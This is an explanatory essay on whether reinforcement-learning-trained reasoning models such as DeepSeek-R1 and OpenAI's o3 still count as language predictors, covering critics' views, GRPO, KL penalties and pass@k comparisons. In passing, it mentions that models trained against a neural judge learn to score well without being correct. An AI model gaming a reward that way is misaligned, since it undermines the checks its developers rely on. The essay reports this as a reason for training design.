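# Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning still count as language prediction when critics' forecasts are scored?

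## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding words. The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and its competitors learn to do this from an enormous body of existing writing. Critics have long argued that next-word prediction would not be enough for dependable reasoning, including serious mathematics. Systems that grew out of next-word predictors now do serious mathematics. But their developers trained them further by having them attempt problems and using a program to reward correct answers, and the models write long reasoning before they answer. Some people take this as proof that the critics were right, because prediction alone was not enough, while others think it proves them wrong, because the systems are still language models.

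OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made training reasoning models by reinforcement learning widely known. In early 2025, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the programmer who created the Redis database, wrote that people who had called LLMs a dead end were now saying that these models "are not just LLMs". He called the claim false and accused them of changing the terminology so that they would turn out to have been right.

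He gave three grounds. First, he wrote that the network is the same kind as before. R1 is a decoder-only model, meaning that each output depends only on the text before it, and nothing inside it does explicit symbolic reasoning. Second, he said that R1-Zero, a sister model, reasons about as well as R1 even though DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates worked examples, and relied on a reward for good chains of reasoning. Third, he cited the s1 paper, in which he said about 1,000 examples were enough to get a model to build complex reasoning steps and solve non-trivial mathematical problems.

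The thousand examples used to train s1 are too few to teach a network mathematics from scratch, so if they bring out the ability, training on ordinary text must have produced most of it. R1-Zero is weaker evidence for this conclusion because reinforcement learning can involve far more practice than a thousand examples, and a critic can reply that the ability came from that practice. Antirez wrote only that the two results "hint" at his conclusion. He also had no access to o1 and assumed that it works as R1 does.

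By December 2025 antirez had stopped hedging about motives. He wrote that those who say long written reasoning turned LLMs into something else "are lying", since the architecture and the next-token target are the same and the model still produces its reasoning one token at a time.

The software developer Simon Willison also leaned towards the opposite reading, though he had no forecast to defend. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he doubted that o3, o1 and similar models still count as LLMs. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, wrote that a lot more was going on in them than next-token prediction. He writes mostly about how to use LLMs and had not argued that they were a dead end.

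François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that tests whether a system can adapt to tasks it has not met before. He had argued that LLMs mostly retrieve and reapply patterns from their training. His analysis for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and wrote that o3 fixes the basic limitation of the LLM paradigm, the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a new task. He credited a search over possible chains of reasoning, but said this account of how o3 works was speculation.

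Chollet also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", while antirez's main point is that the architecture did not change. These claims are compatible because antirez uses "architecture" to mean the design of the neural network, while Chollet uses it to mean the whole procedure that turns a puzzle into an answer, including any search around the network. Much of the dispute comes from using the same words differently, so defining the terms helps.

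### The basic terms

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text a model reads and writes. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that this suits text because the number of possible next words is finite, so a model can spread its probability over all of them even though nobody can say exactly which one will follow. Nobody knows how to do the same for all possible next frames of a video.

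Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Take the three tokens "snow is white", with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "snow" a probability of 0.001 as an opening, "is" a probability of 0.2 after "snow", and "white" a probability of 0.3 after "snow is". Then

$$p(\text{snow is white})=0.001\times 0.2\times 0.3=0.00006.$$

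Next-token prediction trains a network to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. If training raises the probability of the sentence's last token from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of the whole sentence doubles. In practice, developers minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to maximising their product.

A model generates text from the same formula. It picks a first token according to the probabilities, appends it, computes new probabilities given the longer text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. This process is called autoregressive because each token is conditioned on all the tokens before it.

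The product formula is an identity, so it holds for any distribution over sequences, including the distribution of newspaper prose and one that puts nearly all its weight on correct proofs. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't in itself limit what a system could write. A system is limited in practice because a network of fixed size may be unable to compute some of the factors well. For example, the answer to a long multiplication is much harder to guess from the question alone than after the intermediate lines are written.

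Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is called the base model. Base models often respond oddly to prompts. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush. It then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar year 2009, which is the kind of text that tends to surround such a phrase on the internet. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

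Lambert divides the further training into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model good answers and updates it token by token, as in pretraining but on different text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In the newest part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes solutions, a program checks them, and training makes whatever led to the correct ones more likely.

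A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Antirez thinks it helps in two ways. First, it brings relevant information into the text that later tokens depend on, which he compares to an internal search. Second, he argues that through reinforcement learning, a model learns to write tokens that steer it toward a useful reply.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by RLVR, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. People disagree about whether such models deserve their own category. The newsletter Turing Post (2025) presents both positions and favors a separate category, though it grants that the underlying models are still standard autoregressive LLMs. Its July 2026 update complicates the matter because reasoning had by then become an adjustable feature of general-purpose models. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, can turn it up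 or down.

### Four senses of "language prediction"

When someone says that a system is, or is no longer, "just" predicting language, the claim can concern at least four separate properties.

1. **Training objective.** The system's only training was to predict text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use exactly this definition: a language model is "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". They add that it does not matter whether the system works through the string in order.
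2. **Token-by-token generation.** The system produces its output autoregressively. This is what antirez appeals to when he says that the chain of thought comes out token after token.
3. **Answering without long reasoning.** The system goes more or less straight from question to answer. Chollet's contrast between o3 and "single-generation LLMs" belongs mainly here.
4. **Working without other programs.** One model produces the answer by itself, without a calculator, a code interpreter, a proof checker or a second network to grade its attempts.

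None of these definitions implies another. Bender and Koller count BERT, a Google system from 2018, as a language model. It learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, so it meets the training definition without being autoregressive. R1 is autoregressive, but its training included much besides text prediction.

Three systems show that one sense can apply where another doesn't. GPT-3 is the original 2020 version of OpenAI's text predictor. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning model antirez wrote about. The last row is a type of system, a reasoning model joined to Lean, which is a programming language and proof checker. The model writes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error, in which case the model tries again.

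| System | Only training was text prediction | Generates token by token | Answers without long reasoning | Works without other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | No | Yes | No | Yes, when answering |
| Reasoning model joined to Lean | No | The model does; Lean's verdicts come from outside it | No | No |

Some cells in the table need qualification. The third column partly describes how people use a model, since GPT-3 answers directly unless the user's prompt leads it to write out steps. For the adjustable models of 2026, the column describes a setting. R1 needs no other program to answer a question, but its training required one to check its solutions.

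Some systems are also hard to classify under these columns. ARC Prize's test of o3 used 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one, so some procedure had to turn many outputs into an answer. If that procedure only counts votes, it barely qualifies as "another program". If it is a separate network that grades each attempt, the entry in the fourth column should be "no".

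The answer to the title question therefore depends on which property a critic had in mind, and critics have not always kept to one. LeCun, for example, objected to "autoregressive LLMs" that learn to predict the next word from the text before it, in the talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. That description combines the training objective with token-by-token generation. In his conversation with Manyika he said "There's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems in which an LLM proposes many candidates and a separate network picks the best are no longer pure LLMs. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that the newest chatbots are not pure LLMs either, because they combine an LLM with things like perception systems and code for particular problems. Both later remarks are about LLMs combined with other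 programs, so they do not exclude R1, which antirez had chosen as his example because it is a single network whose design is public.

The critics' opponents also choose which sense of the term they use. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described the model behind the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as "a next-word prediction machine" with no tools, in a post that Willison quoted on Hacker News under the username simonw. That description says that the model generates text one token at a time and doesn't use other programs. It leaves out how OpenAI trained the model and how much the model wrote before it answered, the two properties a critic would ask about first.

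Critics can also protect a forecast by stating its exceptions. The forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes Chollet as saying that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty, at least until someone does something like running them in a search loop. Bender and Koller allowed that language models might become important components of a full solution to language understanding. Their thesis was also about meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends by them, and a model's correct proof does not obviously bear on it.

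If, under the training definition, a single stage of reinforcement learning is enough to stop a system being a language model, then ChatGPT never was one, because its training has included RLHF since its release in 2022. A critic who said in 2023 that "LLMs like ChatGPT" would never do serious mathematics was already applying the term to a system trained with reinforcement learning, and cannot consistently say that reinforcement learning stops R1 being a language model. The critic can reply that only RLVR adds the ability in dispute. Lambert describes RLHF as mostly a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability, and RLVR as the stage that raises performance wherever a program can check the answers.

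## What reinforcement learning changes in a text predictor

RLVR starts with a network that has already learned to predict text. Like pretraining, it works by raising and lowering the probabilities that the network gives to tokens. The two stages differ in who wrote the training text and in the criterion for raising a token's probability.

### The two objectives

For text $x$ from a collection $D$ of existing writing, and network weights $\theta$, the loss that pretraining minimises is

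$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the network computes with weights $\theta$. RLVR instead maximises the average reward $r$ over responses $y$ that the network itself writes to questions $q$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,y)\big]$$

The first formula scores each token of a fixed text separately. The second gives one score to a whole response that the network generates, so the training text changes whenever the weights change.

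Pretraining and RLVR can push a model towards different answers to the same puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Suppose that 70% of the answers on the web say 10 cents (an invented figure). Pretraining then pushes the network towards giving "10 cents" a probability of 0.7, because that value minimizes the loss, and a perfect predictor gets the puzzle wrong seven times in ten. If RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of "5 cents", so training pushes that probability towards 1. The predictor would do better if the puzzle appeared in what looked like a textbook, since textbooks contain fewer wrong answers, whereas RLVR rewards the correct answer whatever the surrounding text.

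Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe LLM reasoning in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the text. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every action before the last one earns zero. A model can therefore write 5,000 tokens and receive a single reward, with no indication of which tokens deserve the credit.

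Reinforcement learning also supplies negative feedback, which Lambert counts among the differences between RLHF and instruction fine-tuning. Pretraining has no examples of what not to write, so it makes a continuation less probable only by making others more probable, since probabilities must add up to one.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, gives the algorithm's equations and most of the settings.

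In each training step, the current model writes 16 responses to a question. It samples each token using exactly the probabilities it computes, so the responses differ. A program then checks them. For math problems, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program runs the code against test cases.

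Next, the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and ignore every reward except the one for correctness. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets $A=+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $A=-0.58$. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets $+3.87$ and the wrong ones get $-0.26$, so a correct response has more weight when correct responses are rare. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

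Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of every token in the responses with positive $A$ and lower the probability of the tokens in the others. A correct response may contain a mistake that a later mistake cancelled, and training makes the tokens in both mistakes more likely too.

Two devices limit the change. The full objective for one question is

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

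where $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the new probability to the one the model had when it wrote the response. The clip removes any further gain from raising a probability once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a probability rise elevenfold. The lower limit is then $-9$, and since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, the clip never stops training from pushing a token down. Guo and colleagues found that lower values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance.

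The last term penalizes drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one. This is the average, over text drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much a given amount of drift subtracts from the reward.

If all 16 responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no training signal about correctness. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group is $1-0.98^{16}$, or about 28%. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 16 in a million, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing from that question in that step.

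Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against treating the text before the answer as a record of thought, cite an argument that the kind of reinforcement learning behind R1 is closely related to supervised fine-tuning. The formulas partly support this. In both cases the update follows the gradient of the log-probability of some text. Next-token training gives every text a weight of 1, whereas GRPO, leaving aside the clip and the penalty, gives response $i$ a weight of $A_i$, which may be negative. If GRPO dropped the comparison with the group and gave correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the step would amount to next-token training on the model's own correct solutions.

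Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, bring reinforcement learning closer to language prediction. Their algorithm, JEPO, has no checker. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward is the log-probability that the model then gives to a reference answer. In one example, the problem is to find the $c$ for which the circle $x^2-10x+y^2+6y+c=0$ has radius 1. A chain of thought that completes the square and reaches $34-c=1$ makes the reference answer, 33, very probable, so it earns a high reward. The update also includes ordinary next-token training on the reference answer, given the chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, only this training remains, and JEPO becomes supervised fine-tuning.

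Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On a data set where only some answers can be checked, JEPO did better on a looser measure of matching, since RLVR could use only part of the data. JEPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs, but the measure was how probable the model made a reference proof, which does not show that the model can write correct proofs. Tang and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Still, JEPO makes prediction and reinforcement learning hard to separate cleanly, because it trains a model to predict existing answers and uses reinforcement learning to improve what the model writes before it predicts.

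### R1-Zero

R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, so its results show what reinforcement learning added to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

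A short template asked the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward added two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for following that format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge for these tasks, because a model in long training tends to find responses that score well with such a judge without being correct.

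The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Over the course of training, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At the end of training, it solved 86.7% when its most common answer out of 16 attempts was used. AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek released the base model, so the crawled pages in the pretraining data could have included its problems, though DeepSeek says it removed test material. Leaked problems would also have helped the model at the start of training, so they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

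Part of the gain came from longer answers. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of 10,400 training steps, then doubled the limit. Both the score and response length jumped at that point.

The model needed no worked examples, but it needed questions with known answers. Each step used 32 questions, and the run went through the question set 1.6 times, which works out at about 208,000 questions.

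The intermediate versions of R1 allow a rough comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of well-written reasoning, producing R1-Dev1, which scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, R1-Dev2 scored 74.0%. On a 2024 Chinese olympiad, the two versions scored 58.0% and 73.9%. If the base model's 15.6% is the right baseline, next-token training on those examples raised the AIME score more than the reinforcement learning that followed. However, some of what the examples taught may itself have come from reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek writes that it distilled R1-Zero's reasoning to train other models. The next section considers whether both methods brought out an ability the base model already had.

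DeepSeek's settings also put an upper limit on the size of the reinforcement learning stage. Over 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, the model wrote about 5.3 million responses. If every response had run to the length limit, the total would be about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining. At an average of 5,000 tokens per response, it would be under 0.2%. Each token takes more computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to generate it, a reference model has to score it, and training then has to process it. Even if it takes five times as much, the stage used at most about 7% as much computation as pretraining.

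This estimate describes one run, finished by January 2025. We can infer little from it about the reasoning models of 2026, because a developer can make the reinforcement learning stage many times longer without changing the pretraining. DeepSeek named one obstacle to this in software engineering, where checking a solution takes a long time and slows the whole training loop.

### The ideal result when training penalises drift

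Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived exactly what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would do to a predictor if training worked perfectly and the penalty always measured drift from the base model. The reward in RLHF usually comes from a model of human preferences, but the argument applies to any reward.

Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, and consider the responses $y$ to one question. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

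$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate for the best distribution, with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. Put that into $J$, and the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

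The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The ideal trained model's probability for each response is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward.

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every correct response gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the odds of a correct response are multiplied by that factor. The proportions among correct responses stay as they were in the base model, as do those among wrong responses.

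Take a problem that the base model solves 2% of the time. The odds are 0.02 to 0.98, or about 0.0204. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9, which is 441 times as high, and this requires $\beta\approx 0.164$. The drift from the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.02}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.98}\approx 3.2\ \text{nats},$$

which is 4.6 bits. (Nats use natural logarithms and bits use base 2.) This is the drift for a whole response. Spread over 5,000 tokens, it comes to less than a thousandth of a nat per token. A reader who compared the two models token by token would rarely see them disagree by much.

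As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the wrong responses lose all their probability. The model's distribution becomes the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being correct, at a drift of $\ln 50\approx 3.9$ nats. Korbak and colleagues point out that one can get such a distribution without training, by generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. For this problem, getting a correct response would take 50 attempts on average. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly describe post-training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

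On this view, a model trained with RLVR still predicts text, specifically what the base model would write given that the answer is correct. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that reasoning models are still language models.

Describing training as a reweighting of the base model is less informative than it sounds. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string, so almost any change can be described that way. A program that picks 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular correct proof if conditioned on doing so. But the drift would be about 11,500 nats, and nobody would credit the proof to the random program. The important quantity is therefore the size of the drift. At 3.2 nats, nearly everything came from the base model, with a few bits of selection from the checker.

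In practice, training may be unable to produce even a small drift. If the base model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, raising its success rate to 90% takes a drift of only 18.3 nats. But training can reinforce a success only after the model has produced one, and R1-Zero's entire run produced about 5.3 million responses. A success on such a problem would have to come from skills that the model had strengthened on easier ones, which the formula does not describe because it treats each question separately.

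When it answers a new question, the trained network also has no checker to recognise and discard wrong responses, so it must make them unlikely in advance. Korbak and colleagues concede that a network of a given size may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. A critic can fairly say that whatever the network learned to approximate that distribution is the new ability, even if the change measures only a few bits.

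Actual recipes also depart from the ideal by weakening the penalty or dropping it. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001. Under the formula, that would multiply the odds of a correct response by $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits, so the penalty hardly restrains the model. The formula does not apply exactly, since GRPO replaces the raw reward with a comparison to the group. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and after the first replacement, drift from the base model was no longer penalized.

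*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how far trained models can be treated as conditioned predictors, partly defends the idealisation. It argues that, in practice, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. It cites a finding that, for the same amount of drift, the penalty raised the score on the reward model but did not improve the outcome people wanted. So a missing penalty need not matter much if something else keeps the drift small. That evidence comes from RLHF, and it may not carry over to thousands of training steps against an exact checker.

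Korbak and colleagues also describe what to expect without the penalty that ties the model to its original distribution. The best distribution then puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If a single response scores highest, the model should end up writing only that one. They list fields from translation to code generation in which researchers saw models lose fluency and variety under such training. They conclude that the penalty accounts for the method's success and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the method.

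R1-Zero is a fair test of that conclusion, although it came later and used a different kind of reward. With almost no tie to the base model, it gained more than 60 points on AIME and did not collapse into a single response. A correctness reward gives all correct solutions the same score, so it doesn't favour any one of them, and training stopped well before any theoretical optimum. But R1-Zero lost fluency, and its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

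### What stays and what goes

The architecture and the token-by-token generation stay the same, as antirez insisted. R1-Zero has the same design and number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Most of what the weights encode also appears to survive reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic, yet it scored 88.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that also covers subjects such as law, history and medicine. RLVR gave it no practice in those subjects, so its knowledge of them must have come from pretraining, as must the English and Chinese it needed to read the questions.

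Reinforcement learning changes what a model's output probabilities mean. A base model's probabilities are estimates that anyone can check against new text by counting how often people continue a passage in a given way. After RLVR, a probability of 0.9 for "5 cents" reflects how well that answer did in training, and no longer estimates how often people write it. If a model had matched the distribution of human text exactly, any change of this kind would make it worse at predicting that text. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution, from a policy, which should choose the best action.

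Language mixing shows how little the new objective rewards resemblance to existing text. The base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English, and the checker looked only at the answer and the format, so nothing discouraged switching languages halfway through a solution. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Later training on general data brought R1 back towards what people want to read. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. Their AIME scores were close, at 77.9% and 79.8%.

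Existing text enters the RLVR objective only through the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and only if that reference is the base model. Keeping this penalty strong produces something close to a conditioned predictor, whereas updating the reference along with the model produces a system that began as a predictor and was then optimized for reward. Both systems may get the same score on a mathematics test, so a critic cannot distinguish them by score alone.

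### Bender and Koller's claim about form

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that text prediction is limited in principle, because a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. On their argument, more text would not help, and the system would need a different kind of signal. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to predict the messages between two people stranded on separate islands. However long it listens, when one of them sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to.

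A checker's reward might be such a signal. Bender and Koller discuss a similar one in a second thought experiment, about the programming language Java. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, could not be expected to run a program, because nothing in its training linked the code to what the code does. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from tests, provided its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Such a learner would have partial grounding in addition to form.

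RLVR on programming problems fits that description. The model writes a program, DeepSeek's software compiles it and runs it on test cases, and the result is used to update the weights. Each test gives information about the relation between programs and their behaviour, which Bender and Koller said was missing. So by their own account, their argument does not cover this part of the training.

Training on mathematics problems with known answers is a less clear case. The checker compares two strings, and a critic could say that strings are form. But Bender and Koller also exempted systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because those data sets specify semantic relations between pieces of text. Marking an answer correct specifies a similar relation between question and answer. Bender and Koller left room for doubt about such cases, since one could argue that a system had learned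 to find instances of a relation without understanding the text.

The exemption covers only what the checker can verify. R1-Zero's rewards were for programs, calculations and logic puzzles. With the same rewards, the octopus in the thought experiment would learn whether its arithmetic was right, but nothing about coconuts or rope. Nearly all of R1-Zero's training tokens were ordinary text, and reinforcement learning makes the 2020 argument no stronger or weaker for what the model learned from them.

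Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) disputed that argument in *The Singleton Fallacy*, replying that parts of the debate misrepresented how complicated notions such as meaning and understanding are. They asked whether training an enormous network on all the world's text would be enough, or whether understanding would take something more or something else. RLVR clearly adds something more, but that does not show that it supplies what understanding requires, and a reader who thinks text alone was already enough would not think anything was missing.

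Kambhampati and colleagues raise a difficulty for the view that the checker gives meaning to the model's reasoning. They accept that writing out reasoning steps improves performance. But the reward depends on the answer, and training typically doesn't directly reward or penalize the text before it, so the steps leading to a correct answer may be wrong. When the answer is right, a valid derivation earns the same reward as text that just happens to make that answer more probable.

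## Whether the mathematical ability was already in the pretrained model

The strongest claim for prediction comes from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in March 2023. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that a network has to understand "the underlying reality" behind text to predict it well. Because the text was written by people with thoughts, ideas and ways of doing things, he said, a network that predicts it well enough has to work out what those are. One could then ask the network what a person with great insight would do, and Sutskever thought it had a good chance of extrapolating even if no such person exists.

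Solved exercises make the argument attractive. When a textbook solution reaches the words "and therefore x equals", a network that can work out x will give the correct next token a higher probability than one that has only learned the style of textbooks, so training favours the first network. But the argument assumes a good enough predictor, and a real network has a limited size and still makes mistakes when training stops. It might lower its loss more easily by getting better at names, idioms and formatting, and remain poor at algebra.

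Sutskever did not claim that prediction would be the whole method. In the same interview he said that "this exact paradigm" would probably not be the final form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he expected its successor to combine ideas from the past. When Patel complained that the models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning, Sutskever said they were quite good when allowed to think out loud, and he expected better models and special training to improve this further. OpenAI's o1, released eighteen months later, fits that description fairly well.

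By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In a second interview with the same host, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then does less well in a career than one who practised for 100. His doubt applies to reinforcement learning on narrow tasks as much as to pretraining, and it does not refute his 2023 argument about good prediction.

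Researchers can test part of that argument by comparing a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. If the training only makes the model more likely to write solutions it could already write, then it learned the mathematics through prediction, which deserves much of the credit. A critic who called prediction insufficient would be right about reliability but wrong about where the ability came from. If the trained model solves problems the base model could not, the critic has a better case, because the added ability did not come from existing text. A model may also learn every step of a solution from text but need practice to combine the steps, and then both sides can claim the result.

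### Pass@k

Most of these comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The score on a test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. Reinforcement learning then turns it into a model that solves 95% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. The trained model's pass@1 is $0.95\times0.9=85.5\%$, but its pass@256 is 95%, and the base model overtakes it at 149 attempts. Training therefore raised pass@1 more than fortyfold but slightly lowered pass@256.

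The base model would still be a poor choice for homework, because only about 5 of its 256 answers to a problem are right and nothing marks which ones. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if a popular mistake turns up 3% of the time, since that mistake would appear about 8 times. With a reliable checker, a user can run the model until an answer passes, which takes 50 attempts on average. Programs with good tests can be checked this way, and so can proofs written in Lean. A high pass@k is therefore usable ability where answers are easy to check, and elsewhere it is mostly evidence about what the network has stored.

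### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. On six mathematics tests, the trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models caught up and passed them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Two trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, the high-school competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, but still lost the lead as $k$ grew.

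The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model, which had already been through instruction fine-tuning, solved 23. The trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

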